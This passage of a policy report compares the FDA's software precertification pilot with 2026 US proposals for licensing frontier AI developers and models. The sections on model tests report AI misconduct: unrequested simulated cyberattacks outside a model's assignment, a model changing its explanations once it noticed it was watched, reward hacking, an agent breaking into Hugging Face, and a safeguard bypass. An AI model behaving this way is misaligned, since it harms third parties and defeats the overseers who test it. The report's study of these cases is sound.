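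The FDA can partly answer Thompson's criticism. It wrote in its working model from the start that the full program might need new legislation, and its *Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program Frequently Asked Questions* listed finding out which powers it needed as one purpose of the pilot. Still, much of the criticism is right. Anyone reading the statute in 2017 could have seen that the FDA classifies types of device and can't demand whatever information it likes. The agency did need a pilot to learn how appraisals work in practice, but it would have learned more if Congress had first given it the power to run one properly.

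Thompson also worried that the FDA would ask Congress for "unbridled power" to choose its own mix of requirements. A new law could have given the agency that power if it had told it to certify good companies without saying what a good company was or what a certificate allowed.

### Change plans for individual devices

Congress chose a narrower solution in December 2022, three months after the final report, when it passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The act added "predetermined change control plans" to the device law. A company can now describe the changes it expects to make to a device and how it will test them, and if the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. For example, the maker of software that finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on new images every few months and release each version only if it misses no more tumours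 than the last. The FDA had proposed a similar idea for AI devices in 2019, and Thompson said in 2022 that it had already approved several products this way under the old law. The permission still applies to a particular device, so a new product needs its own plan and an unplanned change may need a new review. These plans weaken the claim that product-based rules can't accommodate frequent updates. However, they work best when the maker knows in advance what will change, and a developer of general-purpose AI often doesn't know what its next model will be able to do.

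### Voluntary reviews of AI models

Congress has never created a system for approving AI models, so an American frontier AI law wouldn't have to fit around a statute like the one that limited the FDA. This makes company-level rules easier to write. But until Congress passes such a law, federal officials have to rely on agreements with companies or on laws written for other purposes.

President Trump tried the first approach on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order required the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could find out whether its model was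 covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it, and work with officials to choose those partners.

This scheme is model-based. A dangerous ability triggers it, and the government does the testing. A company can stay outside it by not submitting its model, because the order has no penalty for refusing. The order cites the president's general authority under the Constitution and the laws, but it doesn't name a statute that would let him require these reviews. It also says that its section on frontier models doesn't authorize any mandatory licensing or approval before release.

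The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework, and leading developers had not seen the details on the day officials were due to brief them. A smaller developer that officials hadn't briefed might have to decide whether to join the scheme without knowing its terms.

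### Export controls used on a model

The order's commitment not to require licences covered only the powers in that section. Another clause preserved agencies' existing authority under other laws, and the Commerce Department used some of that authority ten days later.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company had to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, or face criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night. The government gave no public reason, but *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the decision to an Amazon researcher who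 had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the same technique worked on models that had been on the market for months.

Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a related regulation. The Act lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a licence. The department has often done this to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to the legal website Just Security.

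It is less clear whether this law applies to someone chatting with an AI model. Export rules are designed for goods, software and technical information that cross borders or pass to foreigners. A person using Claude in Paris receives answers, while the model's weights normally stay on the company's servers. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested that an answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. According to an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, this theory doesn't match the letter, which restricted the models themselves and named no such items.

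Commerce and the FDA each wanted to control something that their laws didn't quite describe, so their actions affected people they had no particular reason to regulate. The FDA's special controls would have bound companies outside the pilot, and Lutnick's letter about foreigners led Anthropic to cut off Americans too. The main difference is that Commerce could threaten penalties, so Anthropic had to respond at once. The poor legal fit didn't stop Commerce, which decided quickly and published no criteria. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

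Commerce let some trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 from 26 June and withdrew the controls completely four days later. In a letter quoted by Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on standards and releases for these "and future models". An order about two models had led to promises about the company's future conduct, which look a lot like entity-based regulation. But Congress had not written them, they applied to only one company, and the main pressure to keep them is that Commerce could send another letter.

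### Official influence over releases

OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 that summer after a request from the government, and first gave the model to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

In July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models. The story, reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two unnamed sources, and a White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate, because the June order invites developers to choose early users together with officials, so the government could heavily influence the list without formally approving a release.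 No one has pointed to a statute that would let officials insist on this, but a company that had watched Anthropic lose its two best models overnight might be reluctant to refuse.

ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, goes further, claiming in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria. The news reports support only some cases of pressure and one formal order. A statute could add the powers and limits ARI proposes. Named senior officials could halt a dangerous model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm. Under that rule, the government would have had to go to court by 15 June to keep its restrictions on Anthropic in place.

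### The September accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, applies its commitments to the company. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks that each company should have: controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three layers. None of the three state laws requires such a committee.

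The accord has no statute behind it and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), saw it as a move away from government scrutiny and towards self-policing, the opposite of the June order.

On 3 December, administration officials and the companies agreed on some dates, according to a White House statement cited in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. Missing a date would break a public promise to the president and could embarrass the company, but the accord itself carries no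 penalty.

| Federal measure in 2026 | What it applies to | Legal basis | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Models with advanced cyber abilities | The president's general authority; no statute requiring reviews | No penalty in the order |
| Commerce letter to Anthropic | Two named models | Export-control law, though its reach is disputed | Criminal and civil penalties |
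| Requests to limit releases | Individual new models | No statute cited | Unclear; Commerce might use export controls |
| September accord | The six companies that signed | A voluntary promise | No penalty in the accord |

California law could make some of these promises enforceable. If a company wrote the accord's audit and board commitments into its safety framework, breaking them could become a violation of that law, but the company could also leave them out of the framework.

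The accord may run into the same trouble the FDA had with its nine volunteers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither names a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. Six companies could hire six auditors who measure different things, and officials would have no power to make them report in the same form. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which may help, but those standards would also be voluntary.

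The FDA could offer companies a shorter review of each product in return for letting it examine how they worked. The White House can't offer AI developers the same incentive, because they don't face a federal review. It can offer help with security, or good relations with an administration that has shown it can shut down a model. A company's willingness to cooperate may then depend on who is in office and how much the company fears them.

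Congress could deal with most of these legal problems in a fairly short bill. The bill would have to give a regulator the power to demand the same information from every covered developer and, if Congress wants to require permission, say whether it is granted to a company or for a model. Congress might also want to exempt the information requests from the Paperwork Reduction Act, which covers requests to ten or more people or companies. The Act's regulations presume that a request to all or most of an industry meets that threshold, so the Act could apply even if there are fewer than ten frontier developers.

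## Can a regulator measure how well a company manages safety?

Any law that rewards well-run companies needs a way to recognize them. According to the FDA's final report on its precertification pilot, one premise of the project was that consistent and rigorous development processes result in safe and effective software. The agency spent five years learning how to observe those processes at nine companies, but it assumed the premise was true.

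### What the FDA collected

According to a mid-2019 FDA update, an appraisal took three or four days. The team had at least five members, with expertise in software, medicine, product review, compliance and business operations. The agency and the company agreed beforehand which products and departments the team would examine, and worked together on a list of metrics. During the appraisal, company staff showed how they worked, gave evidence that their methods were effective, and explained how the results influenced their decisions.

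The FDA added ideas from a workshop, public comments and published research, and ended up with more than 250 indicators and metrics. It sorted them into nine categories: complaints, data quality, defects, patients' use of the device, regression testing (checking that a change hasn't broken something that used to work), releases, rollbacks (withdrawing a faulty update), services and security.

Many of the 250 overlapped, because companies used different words and formulas for similar things. Suppose an app has sold 100,000 copies, has 20,000 active users and receives 500 complaints in a year. One company might report a complaint rate of 0.5% of sales, and another might report 2.5% of active users. Both figures are correct, but a regulator can't compare the companies until it makes them use the same formula.

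The most useful finding was that the FDA learned more from data showing that a company's processes worked over time than from the written procedures alone. A procedure might require engineers to fix every serious fault within 30 days, but only the fault log shows how long they took. The agency also noticed that some companies were more mature than others. At a basic level, a company could show that its staff followed the written process. At the highest level, it could point to particular cases in which its data had led it to change a process or a device. A regulator can check whether the company made those changes.

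The appraisals worked less well. The FDA started them without fixed criteria because it didn't want to restrict the design too early, and the results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. It concluded that it would have to define in advance what an appraisal covers and train dedicated teams to carry it out. The FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) still included a plan to test "excellence thresholds", the levels a company would have to reach. After five years, the final report listed examples of indicators and their formulas, but it didn't give the score a company would need on any of them.

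### A test with an invented appraisal

For a while the results looked better. *FDA Validates Streamlined Review of SaMD Under PreCert Pilot* (Mulero, 2019) reported the FDA's mid-2019 findings on software as a medical device (SaMD). Reviewers in the FDA's test on old product files generally said they could still reach a decision when an appraisal summary replaced some of the documents. The agency's final report was much less positive about such summaries.

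The 2019 exercise used a mock summary, which FDA staff wrote from public comments and their visits to the nine pilot companies. The product files were a random selection from different product areas, so the reviewers were apparently not reading about the company that had made the product in front of them. The exercise could show that this set of documents was enough for a decision, but not that a real appraisal would give reviewers any information about a particular company's software. The FDA's 2020 update also found that reviewers varied in which of the missing software documents they needed to reach a result comparable to a normal review.

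The FDA's reports on the pilot describe no comparison between a company's appraisal and later safety problems with its products, such as complaints, recalls or injuries. Such a comparison would have been difficult with only nine companies, especially since the FDA designed the pilot around organizations that had already demonstrated a strong culture of quality. Without some badly run companies for comparison, nobody could have learned whether the appraisals identify them.

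### Safety culture at nuclear plants

Other industries have more evidence. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the term "safety culture" after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and investigators have since found that weak safety culture contributed to other disasters, including the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. But investigators usually look for faults after an accident and rarely examine similar sites where nothing happened. A better test is to measure safety culture at many sites and then compare their safety records.

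*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared workers' views of safety culture with plant performance in American nuclear power. Morrow and Barnes worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and Koves worked for the industry body that owned the survey data. In the summer of 2010, the survey team invited about 100 randomly chosen workers at each site and got 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, which covered 97% of the country's operating plants. Workers rated 110 statements on a scale from 1 to 7, such as whether nuclear safety takes priority over production goals at their station. The researchers averaged each site's answers to 60 of the statements and compared the averages with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011.

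Sites with better safety culture scores tended to have fewer problems. The overall score had a statistically significant correlation with performance in 13 of the 22 comparisons, ranging from -0.26 to -0.45, where 0 means no relationship and -1 means a perfect inverse relationship. For unplanned emergency shutdowns, known as scrams, the correlation was -0.37 in the year of the survey and -0.27 in the following year. Morrow and colleagues call this a medium effect. Squaring the correlations shows that differences in culture scores account for 7 to 21% of the variation in these measures.

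A correlation of -0.37 is a weak basis for judging any one plant. If both measures followed a bell curve, a plant with a below-average culture score would have about a 62% chance of having more shutdowns than average, compared with 50% if the measures were unrelated.

The study also can't show that culture caused the difference. The survey ran from June to August 2010, so some of that year's shutdowns had already happened, and workers at a plant that had just had an emergency might have rated its culture lower. The relationships were generally weaker and less consistent in 2011, when this couldn't have affected the results. Several of the performance measures also depended on the judgement of NRC inspectors, who sort their findings into categories that are meant to reflect culture. Agreement between those findings and the survey is therefore partly agreement between two opinions about culture.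 Shutdowns are better evidence because they are hard to dispute.

The rate of industrial accidents that injured workers had no significant relationship with the overall score in either year. Morrow and colleagues suggest that these accidents are less relevant to an organization's safety culture than the other measures. They also note that nobody has established what score makes a culture "healthy".

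Morrow and colleagues review research on other industries, which points the same way. Earlier studies that pooled many results found correlations of -0.22 to -0.39 between culture and accidents or injuries. Culture had larger correlations, from 0.43 to 0.61, with employees' own reports of how safely they behave, but in those cases the same people were often rating both their workplace and themselves. This research mostly concerns fairly common injuries, so it gives much less reason to think that a survey could predict a rare disaster.

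The NRC's 2011 policy statement encourages plant owners to have a positive safety culture but doesn't require one, which Lochbaum (2014) criticizes in *NRC and Safety Culture*. The evidence supports the NRC's caution on this point, because a legal requirement would need a pass mark, and nobody has one.

Repeating the study on frontier AI would also be nearly impossible. With 63 sites, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.25 to be statistically significant. With ten companies, it would have to be stronger than about 0.63, so the study would probably miss a relationship as strong as the one between culture and shutdowns. A 2003 study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations had this problem. Its correlations mostly pointed in the expected direction but were not significant.

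### Grading AI developers

Outside groups already grade AI companies on safety. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven volunteer experts on AI and its governance graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). They used public documents, research, news reports and a voluntary company survey. These are the overall results from July 2026 and the grades in four of the six areas.

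| Company | Overall grade and score | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | D | F |
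| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- | F |

Every company got a better grade for sharing information than for existential safety, which covers its preparations for keeping control of much more powerful systems. Information sharing also accounts for 10 of the 37 indicators, more than any other area. This is reasonable for an index that aims to make companies more open, but a secretive company with excellent security could do badly, and one that publishes a lot could do fairly well. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely any model behaves in use.

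The experts could grade only what they could see. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, and three of those four failed. Their safety may well be poor, but their scores may be low partly because they didn't respond. Outsiders usually can't see a company's fault logs, its unreleased models, the tests it abandoned, or what happened when a safety team objected to a launch. Outsiders may also be seeing less each year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that frontier laboratories are disclosing less and that independent tests don't always confirm what developers report.

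The index is more useful as a record of broken promises. The reviewers criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause development if their models approached certain dangers. Anyone can check for such changes by comparing two versions of a published policy.

The grades also depend partly on values. The reviewers counted companies' growing military work as a current harm, which other experts might leave out of a safety grade. The institute itself launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for state and federal AI rules in February 2026, according to its web page *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. None of this makes the grades wrong, but a government agency that used similar grades to decide what a company may do would have to defend such grading choices in court.

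SaferAI, a French non-profit, also rates developers, mainly on how they manage risk. Like the Future of Life Institute, it has no power to demand internal records.

Auditors could see more if they worked inside the company. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #83* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they will embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access". An evaluator with that access could read a fault log instead of a policy about fault logs, and the FDA found records like these most useful. But the companies that signed the September accord risk repeating the FDA's mistake, because their deadline for hiring outside auditors falls a month before their deadline for setting minimum standards for their controls. An auditor who starts without agreed criteria may produce a report as vague as the FDA's first appraisals.

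### Thirty firm-years

A regulator cannot avoid these arguments by judging companies on results, because the results that matter most are too rare. Suppose ten companies develop frontier AI for three years, a total of 30 firm-years, and none of them causes a catastrophe. If every company has the same yearly risk, p, and their risks are independent, the chance of this clean record is (1 - p)^30.

| Yearly risk of a catastrophe at each company | Chance that ten companies go three years without one |
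|---|---|
| 1% | 74% |
| 2% | 55% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 20% | 0.1% |

Statisticians usually rule out a level of risk if it would have produced the observed record less than 5% of the time. Here that excludes only yearly risks above about 9.5% per company. A yearly risk of 5% per company would remain quite possible, although at that level ten companies would have a 40% chance each year of at least one catastrophe.

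A clean record is even weaker evidence that a company manages safety well. Suppose a careful company has a 1% risk of catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 5% risk. The careful company has a 97% chance of getting through three years without a catastrophe, and the careless one has an 86% chance. After three clean years, a regulator who initially thought a company equally likely to be either kind would put the probability that it is careful at only 53%. Ruling out a 5% yearly risk with 95% confidence would take 59 clean years.

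Even these figures are optimistic. Companies that use similar methods may share the same weaknesses, so ten companies provide less evidence than ten independent ones would. A company's good record with its 2024 models is also weak evidence of how it will handle its 2027 models. Even a catastrophe would be weak evidence of how well the developer managed safety, because a careful company can be unlucky.

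### Near misses, security tests and repair times

Nuclear regulators face the same problem, since reactor accidents are extremely rare. They rely on smaller events that happen more often. In 2010, American sites averaged about one unplanned shutdown for every 7,000 hours of reactor operation, which gave the NRC dozens of events to compare. AI regulators could similarly count near misses, such as an AI agent that breaks into a system it wasn't allowed to access but does no damage.

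However, a count of near misses depends on how hard a company looks for them. If one developer reports 40 near misses and another reports four, the first may be more dangerous, or it may have better monitoring software and staff who feel free to report mistakes. The NRC's data on allegations, the safety complaints it receives about a plant, are similarly ambiguous. Morrow and colleagues found more allegations at sites where workers saw less of a questioning attitude, and suggest that those workers had lost confidence in the plant's own procedures. But a plant might also have few allegations because its workers are afraid. Shutdown counts are more reliable because a plant can't easily hide a shutdown. The best AI equivalents would be events that software records automatically, or that someone outside the company would notice.

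Security tests avoid this problem because the testers decide how many attempts to make. Suppose testers try 20 different ways of stealing a model from each of two companies, and one company can stop 90% of them while the other can stop half. On average, the better company will stop 18 attempts and the weaker one 10. If the attempts are independent, the weaker company has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of stopping 18 or more. A few weeks of testing can therefore reveal a difference that might not be apparent after decades without a catastrophe.

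Some assessments of AI developers' security already exist. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from RAND, a research organization, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places both companies below level 3. If a law made level 3 the minimum, the difference between "at" and "just below" would determine whether the companies were breaking it. Security is also only part of safety, since a company could protect its models perfectly and still release one that helps people make weapons.

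Independent tests can supply evidence about how models behave. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a 17-benchmark tracker that the start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, which fits their high positions in the Future of Life Institute's index. But Google DeepMind came third in that index, far above xAI, even though its model hacked rewards more often than xAI's. Google's Gemini 4 models were also the best at resisting prompt injection, so a single grade for Google would hide both its weak result and its strong one.

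A regulator could also measure repair times. The FDA's companies already tracked several, including how long defects stayed open and how long it took to recover from a failed release. For an AI developer, a regulator could measure the time between someone reporting a jailbreak and the company blocking it. This repair time is harder to define than one for ordinary software, where an engineer who corrects a wrong dose calculation can test the correction. A developer that blocks one wording of a dangerous request may find that a slightly different wording still works, and it has to decide whether that counts as the same fault.

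### Managing to the score

Once a number affects what a company may do, the company has a reason to improve it in whatever way is easiest. The FDA's examples are vulnerable to this.

| Indicator | How companies calculated it | A way to improve it without improving safety |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint rate | Complaints divided by units sold | Make it harder to complain |
| Defect density | Confirmed defects per thousand lines of code | Look for fewer defects |
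| Defect resolution | Resolved defects minus reopened ones, divided by resolved defects | Record a fault that comes back as a new one |
| Regression test failures | Failed tests divided by tests run again | Add easy tests |

Surveys are at least as vulnerable. The workers in the nuclear study had little reason to lie, because their plant's permission to operate didn't depend on their answers. If it had, managers might have coached them, and many workers would have wanted to protect their jobs. Even in that study, workers rated themselves very favourably. Statements about personal responsibility for safety averaged 6.54 out of 7, and the answers had little relationship with how the plants performed. A regulator therefore can't assume that correlations from a research survey would hold once licences depended on the answers.

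The FDA's experience shows why a regulator should publish its appraisal criteria, even though keeping them secret would make cheating harder. Companies need to know what an appraisal covers, and appraisers need fixed criteria to reach consistent results. The regulator can still make cheating harder by choosing the evidence itself, as a teacher publishes a syllabus but not the exam. It might announce that it will check how quickly a developer investigates warnings from its monitoring software, then pick 30 warnings at random and ask for the full record of each one. It could also take data directly from company systems. The FDA was exploring automated access to company data in 2020, partly to reduce the work of collecting information by hand.

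The NRC also limits the harm from measurement errors by using its measurements mainly to decide how closely to oversee each plant. Every quarter it uses performance data and inspection findings to put each plant into one of five categories. Plants with worse results get extra inspections and meetings with their managers, and in the worst cases the NRC can order a plant to shut down. If the data make a good plant look slightly bad, the main result is some unnecessary inspection. An AI regulator could use imperfect indicators the same way, sending more inspectors to developers that repair faults slowly or fail security tests. It would need much better evidence before it reduced its oversight of a developer because of a good score.

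## Can a company licence replace approval of each model?

The FDA hoped that companies it had certified could sell their lowest-risk software without a review of each product. After five years, it concluded that it needed more work to identify the low-risk devices for which an appraisal of the company would be enough. For moderate-risk devices, it found that appraisals could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity "for all" of them, which leaves room for exceptions. It thought these product reviews were particularly valuable for riskier devices and new types of device.

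A company that makes good heart monitors has shown that it writes software carefully and repairs faults quickly. This is weak evidence that its new cough app can detect pneumonia, because that depends on the app and on the patients who use it. Somebody has to compare the app's answers with what doctors find. Security risks also vary between products, since an attacker could do far more harm through an app that controls an insulin pump than through one that only stores readings.

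Appraisals still had a use, because the FDA found that it could look at a company's development process once and apply what it learned to several devices. In the future system it imagined, reviewers could concentrate on security, clinical data and anything else they couldn't learn from appraising the company as a whole. The pilot produced too few products to measure how much time this would save.

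A frontier AI developer also does many things the same way for all its models. It guards their weights, vets its staff, investigates incidents and decides who can stop a release, and a regulator could examine all of this once a year. The counterpart of the FDA's clinical review would be tests of whether a particular model can help someone make a biological weapon, whether it stays within its instructions when it works alone, and how easily users get past its safeguards.

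These tests are harder than the FDA's. A medical device has an intended use, so the reviewer can check a specific claim, such as how often an app detects pneumonia. A developer of a general-purpose model makes no such claim, so reviewers have to search for dangerous abilities. Product-level review is therefore probably more necessary for frontier AI than for medical software, but the tools for it are worse.

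### Two models from one developer

Appraising the company might be enough if a well-run developer reliably made safe models, but OpenAI's recent models are evidence against that. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published results for GPT-6 Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Next Web, a pre-release version of Astra carried out a simulated cyberattack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards for Astra, so customers would not see these rates in ordinary use.

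OpenAI's own testing ranked the two models the other way round. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that the share of misaligned outcomes in one internal test of computer use fell from 18.8% with Sol to 3.4% with Astra. Both results could be right, because the tests used different tasks and a more capable model may be better at finishing an attack it starts. But anyone who saw only one of the results would misjudge how the models compare.

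Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier. An appraiser visiting the company that summer would presumably have seen much the same staff and procedures behind both models.

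Supporters of company-level rules can fairly cite this example too, because OpenAI's internal process stopped the release without any order from a regulator. But the process worked because somebody tested the model. A company licence can require a developer to run such tests and to give the people who run them the power to delay a launch, but the regulator can't know from the licence what the tests will find.

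### What model tests miss

One weakness of approving each model is that tests can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in every 10,000 long tasks. A reviewer who runs 1,000 such tasks has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need to run about 30,000 for a 95% chance. If customers give the model a million such tasks a day, it will happen about 100 times a day. Behaviour as common as Sol's 6.3% is much easier to catch, since 46 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it.

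Reviewers also have to assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it will later. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning, which developers read to understand what a model is doing, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When researchers tested Astra's ability to evade oversight, it began to recognize that they were watching and changed its explanations to suit the study. Tom's Hardware reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra still struggles to hide its reasoning during complex tasks, so monitoring still has some use. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful.

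A licence that applies only at release does not address harm that occurs before then. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in began during an internal test of hacking ability and involved an unreleased model, according to a Roll Call report cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). An agency that reviewed models before release might not yet have known that this model existed.

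Legislators can make the same mistake when they write emergency powers. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after a serious incident. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or other structured testing. Either limit might exclude the breach that prompted the bill.

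### Licences and stop orders in the 2026 proposals

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license any AI effort above a certain level of ability, and should be able to take the licence away. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body that September. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government later opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI because it feared they would slow development. By the end of 2026, Congress was again considering licensing, in several forms.

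Representative Jayapal's charter framework comes closest to a true company licence. Its conditions include an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board, and quarterly safety certifications that executives would sign under penalty of perjury. Other conditions go well beyond safety, such as a rule that a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Amazon, which rents out computing power and develops its own Nova models, looks like a company this rule would split, although Broadband Breakfast notes that the framework doesn't specify how the rule would apply to particular corporate structures.

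Even Jayapal's framework combines the charter with other controls. Each high-risk system would need approval, government officials and certified nonprofits could keep testing systems in use, and federal inspectors could order a system shut down. These controls would probably do more for safety than the vote in Congress on each large company's charter, because members of Congress are poorly placed to judge whether a laboratory protects its models properly, and a lot can go wrong in the ten years between votes.

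Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would license individual models. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach to new releases. Independent verification organizations, private bodies that a government licenses to test models or audit developers, would do the testing. Schiff had earlier been interested in company-level oversight. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law to require them everywhere.

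The draft SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. This would close the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed, at least for models already past the testing stage. Models would have to meet government standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also make a company set limits on how fast its models' abilities grow and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Approving finished models one at a time could not do that, because the concern is how the company builds them.

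The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would start after 18 months. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the emergency powers would target models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", and violations would carry civil penalties.

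The FRONTIER Act also provides for licenses, but for assessors. As introduced in July, it would have a Commerce official license independent organizations to assess developers' practices and responses to risk, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Developers would not need permission to release a model, but the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the November revision still lets the government block dangerous models.

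Anthropic's draft bill makes a model harder to stop. The government could act only against a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused harm on this scale. The power could still be useful because the test concerns future risk, but a judge with no precedent might want a lot of evidence.

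Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to keep a dangerous model off the market. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic supports this claim, because the draft would have required the department to persuade a judge first. The letter is also the best argument for involving a court, because no other agency reviewed the decision.

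*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to change the bill after safety advocates objected. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that went further. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he proposed that companies assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and that the government be able to block models that independent testers find unsafe.

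California may create its own emergency power to halt a model. In November, a report to Governor Newsom recommended that state officials be able to do this immediately on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The developer could then ask a court to suspend the order. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that independent testing would cover training and development as well as deployment. The state legislature would have to approve all of this.

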